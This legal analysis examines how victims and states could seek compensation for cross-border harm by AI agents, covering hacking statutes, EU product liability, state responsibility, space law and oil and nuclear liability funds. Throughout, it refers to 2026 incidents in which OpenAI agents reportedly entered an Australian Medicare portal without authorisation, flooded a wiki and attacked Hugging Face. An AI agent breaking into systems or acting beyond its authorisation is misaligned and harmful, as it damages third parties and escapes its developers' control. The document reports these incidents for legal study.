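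In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Supreme Court held that private claimants could recover under a racketeering statute only for injuries in the United States, even though the statute reached some conduct abroad. A defendant would argue that the same limit applies to the hacking statute, and the outcome is uncertain. The hacking statute also requires intentional access and bars suits for negligent design of software, but the most natural complaint against OpenAI is that it was careless.

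California's own computer crime law fits agents better, because it treats anyone who causes, "by any means", access to a computer in another jurisdiction as having accessed it personally. The claimant must still prove knowledge. An ordinary negligence claim avoids most of these limits, because it does not rest on a federal statute. Californian judges would apply their own law to that claim unless a party showed that Austrian law differed. If it did, they would apply the law of the place whose interests would suffer more if its law were not used.

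#### A foreign government as claimant

Foreign governments can sue in US courts much as companies can, provided the United States recognises them and is not at war with them. Mexico sued American gun companies in 2021 over violence by cartels armed with their products. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico in 2025 under a statute that shields gunmakers, not because the claimant was a government.

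Australia could therefore sue OpenAI in California for the cost of repairing the portal, but it would have to frame the claim as a loss to property, not as a penalty. By suing, it would give up its immunity from counterclaims arising out of the same events. OpenAI could also demand documents about how Services Australia had maintained a server that let outsiders run commands.

### The EU's new product liability rules

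The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) solves part of the jurisdiction problem by giving some victims a defendant inside Europe. Products on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 rules, but an AI system can come under the new rules if a later update or continued learning substantially changes it.

Under the directive, software now counts as a product, whether installed or used online, unless it is free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer whose design allows unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm, so it cannot defend itself simply by showing that nobody programmed the agent to delete a stranger's files. But it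 may have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law has removed that defence.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the company that imported the product or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, a firm that stores or ships the product can be liable. A distributor can also be liable if it fails to name one of these parties within a month of being asked, as can some online marketplaces. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. For a downloaded agent, the European subsidiary that sells it would often be the importer. The victim could sue that subsidiary where the harm occurred because it is domiciled in the EU. Contract terms cannot exclude its liability to the victim.

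The directive does not protect companies or cover unreleased test agents, and people can claim only for death or injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Purely financial loss or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself. Even partly professional use of data rules out a claim for it, which is a stricter rule than for other property. If a commercial agent had flooded DseWiki in 2027, a claim over the wiki's data would probably have failed on that ground because the wiki is about software development, even though its moderators were unpaid.

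Businesses and public bodies must therefore rely on national laws that require fault. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have eased their burden of proof. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) reads the two proposals together as evidence that EU lawmakers saw a gap in liability for AI. If so, they closed that gap for consumers but not for companies.

### What the parent-company cases cost

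The closest examples of suing a large company far from where the harm happened come from mining and oil. In three English cases, communities in Africa and Brazil sued parent companies in London over damage that a subsidiary or joint venture had caused in their own countries.

| Case | Harm | Sued | Right to sue in England settled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vedanta v Lungowe* | Pollution from a copper mine in Zambia | 2015 | 2019 | Settled in 2021, with no admission of liability |
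| *Okpabi v Shell* | Oil spills in the Niger Delta | From 2015 | 2021 | Ruling on preliminary issues in 2025, with the full trial set for 2027 |
| Mariana dam claim against BHP | Collapse of a mine-waste dam in Brazil, 2015 | 2018 | 2022 | BHP found liable in November 2025, with damages left for a later stage |

In each case the parties spent four years or more arguing about whether the claim could go ahead in England. In *Vedanta*, the Supreme Court accepted that Zambia was the natural place for the trial. It let the 1,826 villagers continue their claim in England because they could not find the money or lawyers experienced enough to bring such a claim at home. In *Okpabi*, two lower courts had thrown the case out before Shell disclosed its internal documents. The Supreme Court ruled that they had been wrong to conduct what amounted to a trial on written evidence so early.

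The Mariana dam claim shows that a national court can hold a company liable for harm abroad, but that doing so can take a great deal of money and effort. About 620,000 people sued BHP in England. The first judge stopped the case as unmanageable, but the Court of Appeal revived it. In 2025 the High Court applied Brazilian law and held BHP strictly liable as a polluter and also liable for its own negligence, although a joint venture had run the dam. By then, BHP and its partner Vale had agreed a settlement with the Brazilian authorities worth about $30 billion, and the parties were left arguing over which claimants had already been paid for which losses. An American investment firm had agreed to lend the claimants' lawyers more than $500 million.

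These cases matter for AI mainly when a parent company builds a model and a foreign subsidiary deploys it. The Supreme Court looked at how far the parent had taken over, supervised or advised on the subsidiary's operations, and said that a parent may incur responsibility by publishing claims of control that it does not exercise. AI companies publish detailed safety frameworks, and a victim's lawyer would search them for promises about how the whole group tests and monitors its agents.

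Investors paid for the Mariana claim because one disaster had harmed hundreds of thousands of people under one country's law. Similar funding is harder to get for claims over the websites that OpenAI's agents misused, because the sites are scattered across several countries and most of the owners lost little. If the owners sued together, a judge would have to apply several laws to dozens of small claims.

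### Whether national courts are enough

Supporters of national courts can cite the UK taskforce's view that existing law is largely adequate. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* sums up this view as "autonomy does not create a liability vacuum". Courts can also force a company to take part, unlike voluntary schemes, and their rulings help later claimants. The Nigerian communities won their Supreme Court appeal partly because of the same court's decision in favour of the Zambian villagers two years earlier.

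The first rulings on AI agents may well come from California, where the attorney general's case is pending, as is the non-profit's suit over the Hugging Face attack (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The non-profit wants an order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). A reasoned judgment on what a careful developer should have done would help a lawyer in Graz, but companies often settle before that point. Neither Bhopal nor *Vedanta* ended in a ruling on whether the parent company was liable.

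Tran argues against relying on national courts because AI supply chains inherently cross borders, while liability law stops at them. In one example, a Southeast Asian firm builds a medical chatbot on an American model. Local courts can reach the local firm, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. In another, an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but he did not sue. Tran's paper is conceptual and does not measure how often such claims fail. The jurisdiction rules still support the argument, because Leitner's access to a court could depend on which side of the Austrian border a server is on.

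Courts in several countries may also hear cases about the same incident. Inside the EU, when the same parties litigate the same claim in two countries, the second court must wait for the first. This rule does not apply when each victim sues separately, although judges may choose to pause related cases. No such rule applies between the courts of Austria and California. A judge in one country could hold that thousands of junk pages are damage to property, while a judge in another treats them as a nuisance that requires no compensation. Such differences exist in other fields too, and higher courts or legislation sometimes narrow them. These differences leave companies that run agents worldwide unsure which standard of care to meet, and they favor victims who can afford to choose the court.

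Most victims cannot afford to sue in national courts. In Austria the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs, which is a serious risk for Leitner, a retired software developer, in a case against OpenAI. In the United States each side normally pays its own costs, and lawyers often work for a share of the damages, but a share of Leitner's damages would not cover a week of a lawyer's work. His cheapest option may be San Francisco's small claims court, which hears individuals' claims of up to $12,500, generally without lawyers. He would get no discovery there and could not appeal if he lost. A small business with $60,000 in repair costs is in a worse position, because its claim is too large for that court and too small to attract funding for a transatlantic lawsuit.

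## Claims by one state against another

When a lawsuit abroad would cost more than it could recover, a victim can ask their own government to take up the claim with the other state. A government can also claim for harm to its own systems. Australia, for example, could bring a claim over the Medicare statistics portal that an OpenAI agent entered in June 2026. The claim would be against the United States, not OpenAI, and Australia would have to show that the United States itself had broken international law.

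The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, drafted the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as binding custom. Under the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001), a state is responsible when an act or omission legally counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations.

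### When an agent's conduct is the state's own

A state is responsible for everything its public bodies do in their official role, even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions. The rule's drafters had disobedient officials in mind, but a tribunal would probably be no more lenient if a ministry's AI agent disobeyed. Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity, argues that a state deploying AI in cyber operations should be responsible for any harm it could reasonably have foreseen, whatever it intended, which would rule out poor testing as an excuse.

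A private company's conduct normally does not count as the state's. The main exceptions are when the company uses governmental powers the law has given it, when it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and when the state later "acknowledges and adopts" the conduct as its own. State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct the state's.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, has read the control exception narrowly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because nobody had proved that it effectively controlled the operations in which the abuses took place. Adoption is also hard to show. The clearest example is Iran, whose leaders endorsed militants' seizure of the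 US embassy in Tehran in 1979 and decided to prolong the occupation. An American official who only defended OpenAI's safety record would not be adopting the company's conduct.

Nothing public suggests that the US government directed the research task that led the agent to the Medicare portal. The US could be responsible if an intelligence agency hired a company to collect data on foreign health systems and the company's agent broke into one without being told to. The Commission's commentary suggests that this would depend on whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. A break-in to get the data the agency wanted looks incidental.

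Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* concludes that the actions of ordinary commercial agents are not directly attributable to a state. A claimant must therefore rely on the state's own failure to exercise due diligence.

### Where due diligence comes from

The United States won the case that established the duty. Fumes from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted about seven miles to the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In a 1935 treaty, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932 and to let a three-member tribunal decide the rest. In 1938, in the first of two awards reprinted in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), the tribunal granted another $78,000 for damage to land and timber. It refused to compensate local businesses whose customers had become poorer, because that loss was too indirect, and it would not repay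 the US government's spending on investigating the fumes.

The Trail Smelter tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is of "serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing. It imposed emission controls on the smelter and held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct. The case is a limited precedent because Canada had already accepted responsibility for the damage in the treaty that created the tribunal. The tribunal also found no earlier international decision on air pollution and relied largely on disputes between American states.

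The ICJ applied a broader version of the duty in its first contentious case. In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible because it had known about them and had not warned the ships. The court based this partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states, according to the extract in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016).

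Most of the argument in the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) was about what Albania knew of a minefield off its coast. The court held that control of territory does not prove that a government knew, or should have known, of an unlawful act there. But a victim state rarely has access to direct evidence, so it may rely on inferences that leave no room for reasonable doubt. Several facts supported an inference that Albania knew. It had kept a close watch on the channel and had fired towards British ships. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. The court's experts found on site that lookouts could see and hear a blacked-out boat on a moonless night. Albania's failure to investigate after the explosions also counted against it.

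*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned a private operator. Uruguay had authorised two foreign-owned mills on the river it shares with Argentina, and one of them went into operation. The ICJ said that due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules and enforce them vigilantly against public and private operators. A state must also assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border. The court declared that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify the two countries' river commission before authorising the mills, but found that Argentina had not proved that the working mill polluted the river unlawfully. It awarded Argentina no money.

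*Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* is the best guide to how the International Court of Justice calculates compensation, although the harm in that case was caused by Nicaragua's own government. Nicaragua had dug channels through a protected wetland in Costa Rica and stationed soldiers there. The court's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018) records that Costa Rica claimed about $6.7 million and Nicaragua conceded at most $188,504. The court awarded $378,890.59, including $120,000 for the damaged trees and other lost benefits of the wetland, and about $236,000 for expenses such as monitoring flights and a dyke. ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups, reports that Nicaragua paid in full on 8 March 2018.

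Nicaragua brought its own claim over a road that Costa Rica had built along the border river. In 2015 the court held that Costa Rica should have assessed the road's environmental impact before building it. Nicaragua got no compensation because it had not shown that the road caused significant harm.

The ICJ took the duty further in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It found that states must use all means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate system, under a stringent standard of diligence. A state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions, even though the emissions are not its acts. This comes close to the argument Australia would need to make about AI companies. But the court was interpreting decades of environmental treaties backed by a scientific consensus, and neither exists for AI agents. Advisory opinions are also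 not binding, though governments and courts give them great weight.

### Whether the duty covers cyber operations and AI agents

Governments disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts involving information technology. The EU and its member states regard due diligence as a legal obligation online. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to show that due diligence is a general legal obligation, a position in tension with its own successful claim in *Trail Smelter*. The United Kingdom also doubts that a specific rule exists for cyberspace.

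Since 2017, Australia's published position has been only that a state aware of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory, and able to stop it, "should" take reasonable steps to do so. To win a claim over the portal, Australia would have to argue for a stronger duty, and American lawyers would cite this position against it.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by experts convened by a NATO-affiliated research centre, treats the duty as binding but sets demanding conditions. The state must know, or have reason to know, about the operation. The operation must affect a right of the victim state and have serious adverse consequences. Most of the experts rejected a general duty to monitor networks or prevent operations that had not yet begun.

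Those who think the duty is already binding argue that *Corfu Channel* stated a general principle, which needs no new custom for each new technology. Others reply that governments would hardly have drafted a voluntary norm in 2015 if they had thought themselves already bound. The first view seems more persuasive in an extreme case, such as when a government knows that a company's agents are disabling foreign hospitals and does nothing. A tribunal would have much more trouble applying the duty to a single intrusion that no official knew about.

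The law on AI agents is less settled. Just Security's article, which presents work by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, concludes that states "arguably" have a duty to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents. On this view, the duty protects other states and also private companies and individuals abroad, and it covers both malfunctions and misuse. The article also gives the main objection, that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm and an agent's actions may be unpredictable.

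Sayapin, in *International Law for a Fragile World*, proposes changing the duty so that states must manage risks continuously, before harm becomes visible, and require assessments before companies deploy high-impact AI systems. This would cover a developer that tests a dangerous model on the open web. But the proposal mostly describes what the law should become, and Sayapin accepts that state practice on cyber operations is uneven. A tribunal would be reluctant to apply it to events in 2026.

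### What Australia would have to prove

#### Knowledge

Knowledge is the weakest part of Australia's case. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, citing Reuters, reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents had attacked the platform. That attack took place in July, after the agent had entered the Medicare portal on 19 June, Canberra time. Nothing public shows that any US official knew of the Medicare intrusion, or of the agents on DseWiki, at the time.

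Australia could argue that the United States should have known, because AI companies had been publishing tests of their models' hacking abilities for years. The climate opinion gives this argument some support because it ties diligence to the available science. The United States would reply that knowing about a general risk is different from knowing about a particular act. Albania had lookouts watching the water where the mines lay, but no government official was watching OpenAI's test runs.

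The position would be different for events after July. If US authorities learned during the summer that OpenAI's agents had broken into foreign systems and did not pass this on, Australia could compare their silence to Albania's. But a warning in August would only have let Australia learn of the intrusion sooner, because it was already over.

#### Capacity and reasonable steps

The United States had the general capacity to act, since it has police, courts and the power to regulate a company in San Francisco. It could not realistically have stopped the intrusion as it happened, at around 4 to 5 a.m. Canberra time according to Information Age. The argument would therefore be about what the government should have done beforehand.

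American lawyers could point to federal hacking laws and to a California statute that has required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. California's law counts because international law treats a regional government's conduct as the country's own. For the same reason, California's lawsuit against OpenAI would be evidence of American diligence, although it came five months after the intrusion. Australia would reply that none of these laws stopped a company from giving internet access to a model that lacked the usual safeguards, and that *Pulp Mills* requires a country to have risky projects assessed in advance.

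The United States could also ask what Australia requires of its own companies. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal relied partly on a Swiss case about a shooting range near the border between two cantons. The court held that nobody could demand more precautions near a border than inside a canton. Australia was still preparing its AI legislation in late 2026, so it would be asking the United States to have adopted rules that Australia itself did not have.

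#### Significant harm

Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, probably damaged any future Australian claim when he tried to reassure the public. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), he called the impact "relatively minor" and said that nobody had compromised the system itself. Australia would find it hard to argue before a tribunal that the same incident had serious consequences. The Commission's separate 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only activities whose physical consequences create a risk of significant harm, and reading files on a server has no physical consequences.

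Australia could answer that its complaint is about an intrusion into a government's computers, which violates its sovereignty however little damage it does. Some governments, including France's, take a broad view of sovereignty online, but others do not, and states have long tolerated spying, which also involves reading other governments' secrets. If the US government could lawfully have carried out the intrusion itself, it is hard to see why it had to stop a company from doing so.

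#### What Australia could recover

A state that proves a breach is entitled to full reparation, which can include compensation for financially measurable loss and "satisfaction", such as an apology. It can also ask for guarantees that the breach will not happen again. A tribunal must take account of any carelessness by the victim, so the United States could point to the flaw in the portal.

Compensation would probably be small. In Costa Rica's case, the ICJ refused to reimburse officials' regular salaries because Costa Rica had not shown any extraordinary staff costs. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight on the portal, but according to Information Age, their security centre operates around the clock. Overtime and invoices from outside specialists would be safer items to claim. The court also cut the sums for satellite images and reports that did not relate solely to the unlawful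 activity, so an agency in this position should keep separate accounts for each incident from the first day.

### Liability without fault: the space treaty

Space law avoids most of these problems. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim state does not have to prove carelessness or knowledge. The launching state is liable even if a private company owned the satellite, because states accepted responsibility for their companies' space activities in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. That treaty also requires states to authorise and continuously supervise those activities.

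Canada is the only state to have made a claim under the convention. In January 1978 *Cosmos 954*, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed roughly C$6 million of it, the part it would not have spent otherwise. The Soviet Union settled for C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability. Canada recovered only about half its claim, even though there was no serious dispute about where the debris came from.

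A similar treaty for AI would make the United States liable for the portal regardless of what its officials knew. It would also give governments a strong reason to supervise developers, as they do with rocket companies. But there are only a few hundred rocket launches a year, and governments license each one and register what goes into orbit. A single AI company can start thousands of agents in an afternoon, using servers in several countries, so it would often be unclear which state had "launched" an agent, and states have little reason to accept unlimited liability for activity they cannot count.

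The space treaty would not have covered the Medicare case even if its drafters had included software. It defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. Canada argued that radioactive debris on its land was damage to property, and the Soviet Union never conceded the point. Copied files would be even harder to fit within that definition. Most treaties on tankers and nuclear plants instead make the operating company liable, so governments do not have to pay.

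### Getting a state before a court

No state has to appear before an international court without its consent. Each defendant in the older cases had consented in some form, sometimes long before the dispute arose.

| Case | How the dispute reached a decision | What the claimant received |
|---|---|---|
| *Trail Smelter* | Canada signed a treaty for this dispute | $428,000 in total |
| *Corfu Channel* | Albania accepted jurisdiction by letter, then by special agreement | Award of £843,947, which Albania refused to pay; settled in 1992 for $2 million |
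| *Pulp Mills* | A 1975 treaty on the shared river | A declaration |
| *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* | A 1948 regional treaty, the Pact of Bogotá | $378,890.59 |
| *Cosmos 954* | Negotiation, with no tribunal | C$3 million |

Australia has no comparable treaty with the United States that clearly covers the portal. It accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction only towards states that do the same, and the United States withdrew its acceptance in 1985. Both countries belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, under which a dispute goes to arbitration or the ICJ only if both sides agree. The newer UN cybercrime convention lets one member take another that has not opted out to the ICJ if arbitration cannot be arranged, but the United States has not signed it.

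The UN General Assembly can vote to ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on a legal question without the consent of the states in dispute. It did this on climate change after a campaign led by Vanuatu. It could also ask what states must do to prevent harm by AI agents that private companies run. The opinion would not settle Australia's claim or order anyone to pay, but it could resolve much of the disagreement about due diligence.

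A state can normally take up an individual's claim only if the person is its national. The person must also normally have tried the other state's courts first, a rule known as exhaustion of local remedies. Austria could therefore act for Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, only if he is Austrian, and it could not act for the wiki's separate operator if that person is, say, German. Before Austria could act, Leitner would ordinarily have to sue in California and lose, probably on appeal as well.

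He might escape that requirement. In 2006 the International Law Commission proposed an exception for victims who had no relevant connection with the responsible state when the injury happened. The exception makes sense for people who never chose to deal with a foreign country and whom a foreign agent found online, but it is less certain that it is already law. The requirement would not affect Australia's claim over its own portal, since the state itself was injured. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal took a similar approach when it treated the American case as one claim for damage to national territory, although private farmers had suffered much of the loss.

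A state that has no court to hear its claim can take countermeasures, meaning that it temporarily stops performing one of its obligations towards the state that wronged it. It must first demand reparation and offer to negotiate, and its response must be proportionate to the injury. Countermeasures would be risky for Australia, because if the United States had not breached any duty, Australia would be the one in breach. Measures that break no obligation, such as summoning an ambassador, do not carry this legal risk.

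Governments also weigh a claim against everything else they want from the other state. Australia relies on the United States for defence and intelligence, and the sums at stake over the portal are tiny by comparison. Any rule Australia established would also bind it when an Australian company's agent did damage abroad. No government brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union after the 1986 Chernobyl explosion contaminated farmland across Europe, though several had real losses. Costa Rica did sue Nicaragua, and waited more than seven years from its application to the payment.

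Albanese took the complaint to OpenAI instead. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that he raised "extreme concern" with Sam Altman, and the company apologized within a week of his making the breach public.

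## Operator liability and compensation funds

Oil tankers and nuclear plants can also harm people in other countries. Governments wrote treaties that let victims claim compensation from the company responsible for the ship or reactor, so that states would not have to fight each other over every accident. Victims do not have to prove that the company was careless or that any government failed in its duties.

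The design has six parts. Liability is strict. A rule called channelling sends every claim to a single company, usually the operator. That company must carry insurance, and in exchange the treaty caps what it owes. A fund covers losses above the cap. Only certain courts can hear the claims, and the other member states must enforce their judgments. The parts depend on one another. For instance, few insurers will cover unlimited liability, and strict liability does little for victims if the company has no assets and no insurance.

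### An oil spill in numbers

The oil spill compensation system was created after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* was wrecked in 1967, polluting British and French beaches. IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), from the London organisation that pays the claims, contains the current treaties. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, the ship's registered owner is liable for pollution damage in a member state's territory and waters. The owner can avoid liability only by proving that war or an extraordinary natural event caused the damage, that a third party caused all of it on purpose, or that it resulted from a government's neglect of lights and other navigational aids.

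Victims cannot sue the crew, the pilot, the charterer or the salvors unless those people intended the damage or acted recklessly, knowing that it would probably result. The owner can still try to recover the money from them afterwards. Channelling therefore leaves the businesses involved, rather than the victim, to argue about who was to blame.

The treaty's cap depends on the size of the ship and is set in special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth roughly $1.35 in recent years. The cap is 4.51 million SDR for ships of up to 5,000 gross tons. Each further ton adds 631 SDR, up to a maximum of 89.77 million. For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, the cap is 4,510,000 + (95,000 × 631) = 64,455,000 SDR, or about $87 million.

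The owner's insurer pays that layer. The 1992 Fund then brings the total up to 203 million SDR. In countries that have also joined the Supplementary Fund, a third layer raises the total to 750 million. The table shows what this tanker's victims would receive, in millions of SDR.

| Proven claims | Funds the country has joined | Owner's insurer | 1992 Fund | Supplementary Fund | Each claimant gets |
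|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Either or both | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 300 | 1992 Fund only | 64.5 | 138.5 | None | 68% |
| 300 | Both | 64.5 | 138.5 | 97 | 100% |
| 1,000 | Both | 64.5 | 138.5 | 547 | 75% |

When claims exceed the total available, each claimant receives the same percentage of their claim. The Fund often pays only part of each claim at first, until it knows how many more are coming. When the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, before the Supplementary Fund existed, the limit was about €172 million. Spanish courts later valued the damage at well over €1 billion.

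Oil companies finance both funds. Anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year in a member state has to contribute. The 1992 Fund's general levy for 2025 was £8 million, spread over 1.4 billion tonnes, according to IOPC Funds (2025). That is about half a penny a tonne. The Fund raises separate levies for big spills, such as £15 million for the *Marine Honour*.

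IOPC Funds (2025) reported that local claims offices received 34,832 claims after the *Terranova* sank and spilled oil off the Philippines in July 2024. The first 21,028 to enter the claims system averaged about 35,000 pesos ($600). Few of those claimants could have paid for a lawsuit against a shipowner, and Helmut Leitner, whose wiki OpenAI's agents overran, is in much the same position.

The other spill came from a barge that a tug had been towing near Tobago in 2024. Angola arrested the tug, but it escaped that November. Even so, the Fund paid nearly TT$44 million (about US$6.5 million), according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *TT receives nearly $44m in compensation for 2024 Tobago oil spill*. A claimant must still prove that the oil came from a ship. A similar fund for agents could pay a victim who proved that an AI agent caused the damage but could not find out whose it was.

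Under the treaty, only the courts of a member state that suffered damage can also hear the claims. Other members must enforce the judgment without reopening the case, unless the winner obtained it by fraud or the defendant had no fair chance to respond. Leitner would be able to sue in Austria and enforce the judgment abroad, neither of which he can do now.

By 2025 the IOPC Funds had dealt with nearly 160 spills and paid out about $1 billion, and more than 120 states had joined.

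### Nuclear accidents and Chernobyl

The Paris Convention of 1960 covers mainly Western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to countries worldwide. Both channel claims to the nuclear plant's operator even more strictly than the oil treaties do, so victims generally cannot sue the firm that supplied a faulty valve. Tran, who compares these systems with AI, notes that the operator is liable even for harm caused by a terrorist attack, because the operator is presumed to be best placed to protect the plant.

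Governments fund much of the nuclear compensation system. Under the Paris arrangements, according to Tran, at least €700 million comes from the operator's insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from the member states together. A third treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, took effect in 2015, and its members include the United States, Japan and India. Under this treaty, the country where the plant stands guarantees 300 million SDR. The members then contribute to a common pool, largely in proportion to their nuclear capacity, and the treaty reserves half of the pool for victims outside that country.

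Claimants in nuclear accidents generally have to sue in the country where the accident happened, whereas claimants in oil spills can sue where the damage happened. For the 2026 incidents, the nuclear rule could require all claimants to sue in California.

Foreign victims of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster received nothing from the Soviet Union, which belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention on nuclear liability. West Germany, Sweden and Britain were among the countries that compensated their own farmers with public money. Soviet membership would have changed little, because the Vienna Convention let a country limit the operator's liability to $5 million, a sum tied to the 1963 gold price and worth perhaps $50 million by 1986, and claimants would have had to go to Soviet courts.

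Governments responded with a 1988 protocol that linked the Paris and Vienna systems, so that victims in a member country of one could claim for an accident in a member country of the other. Another protocol raised the Vienna minimum to 300 million SDR in 1997.

Tran recounts that Germany and Austria objected to channelling during the drafting of the Paris Convention, arguing that it put a heavier burden on operators than they could bear and let other negligent companies escape liability. Austria never ratified the convention. Its 1999 law lets people who suffer nuclear damage in Austria sue there, and it does not shield suppliers from liability.

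### Treaties that never took effect

Governments tried to extend the model to other dangerous industries and failed three times.

| Treaty | Harm covered | Ratifications needed | Ratifications obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugano Convention (1993) | Damage from any activity dangerous to the environment | 3 | None |
| Basel liability protocol (1999) | Accidents while hazardous waste is moving between countries | 20 | About 12 |
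| Kiev protocol (2003) | Industrial accidents that pollute shared rivers and lakes | 16 | 1 |

The Lugano Convention was too broad. It covered everything from chemical works to genetically modified organisms and set no cap on liability, so companies and insurers could not tell how much they might owe. In 2004 the EU adopted its own directive on environmental damage, which left EU members with little reason to ratify the convention.

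The Basel protocol made the waste exporter liable until the disposal company took over. Most of the countries that ratified it were developing ones worried about receiving waste, while the rich countries whose companies would have paid stayed out.

The Kiev Protocol followed a spill in January 2000, when cyanide from a Romanian gold mine killed fish along the Tisza river in Hungary. Twenty-four countries signed the protocol, but only Hungary ratified it.

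The oil regime had advantages that these treaties lacked. Tankers carry a narrow range of products, and chemists can often match spilled oil to a particular ship. Shipowners already insured one another through mutual associations called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which cover about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Most coastal countries import oil but also fear spills, so they stood to gain as victims even if their companies had to pay. A convention on chemicals and other hazardous cargoes at sea, adopted in 1996 and revised in 2010, copied the oil design but had to keep count of thousands of substances, and was still not in force in late 2026.

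Ports made the oil treaties enforceable. A member state must make sure that every tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil into or out of its ports is insured, whatever flag it flies, so owners from countries outside the treaty need cover too. The system is weaker against ships that avoid these checks. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* reports that members at a November 2025 meeting worried about tankers carrying Russian oil, because the 1992 Fund might have to pay more if an owner or insurer could not.

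The United States never joined the 1992 oil conventions. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, with its own fund and higher liability limits, and let individual states impose unlimited liability. The United States was rich enough to run its own system, and oil receivers in other countries could finance the international one without American contributions. An AI treaty would be much harder to finance without American companies.

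### Proposals for strict AI liability

No treaty of this kind for AI is under negotiation, but liability without fault is now being discussed in American politics. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks courts are unlikely to impose it under existing law if they regard AI as socially useful. Keith Porcaro, by contrast, argued in Tech Policy Press that advanced AI fits an existing category of American tort law, ultrahazardous activities such as blasting, because care cannot remove all the risk it poses to digital infrastructure.

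Representative Lori Trahan drafted a bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). A rival bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would keep a form of fault by making developers liable only if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

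The most detailed text is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill published in July 2026 for American states to adopt. It declares that developing, training and releasing the most powerful AI models is abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm and could not argue that the model had acted on its own. Terms of service could not force victims into arbitration. The bill also covers some harm abroad, because it applies if the model was on sale in the state or accessible from it. If California adopted it, a hospital in Brazil might be able to sue there over a model that Californians can buy.

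Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has argued for years that liability is the best tool for controlling AI risk. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three legal changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Stanciuc reported that Weil has also warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law could leave nobody liable.

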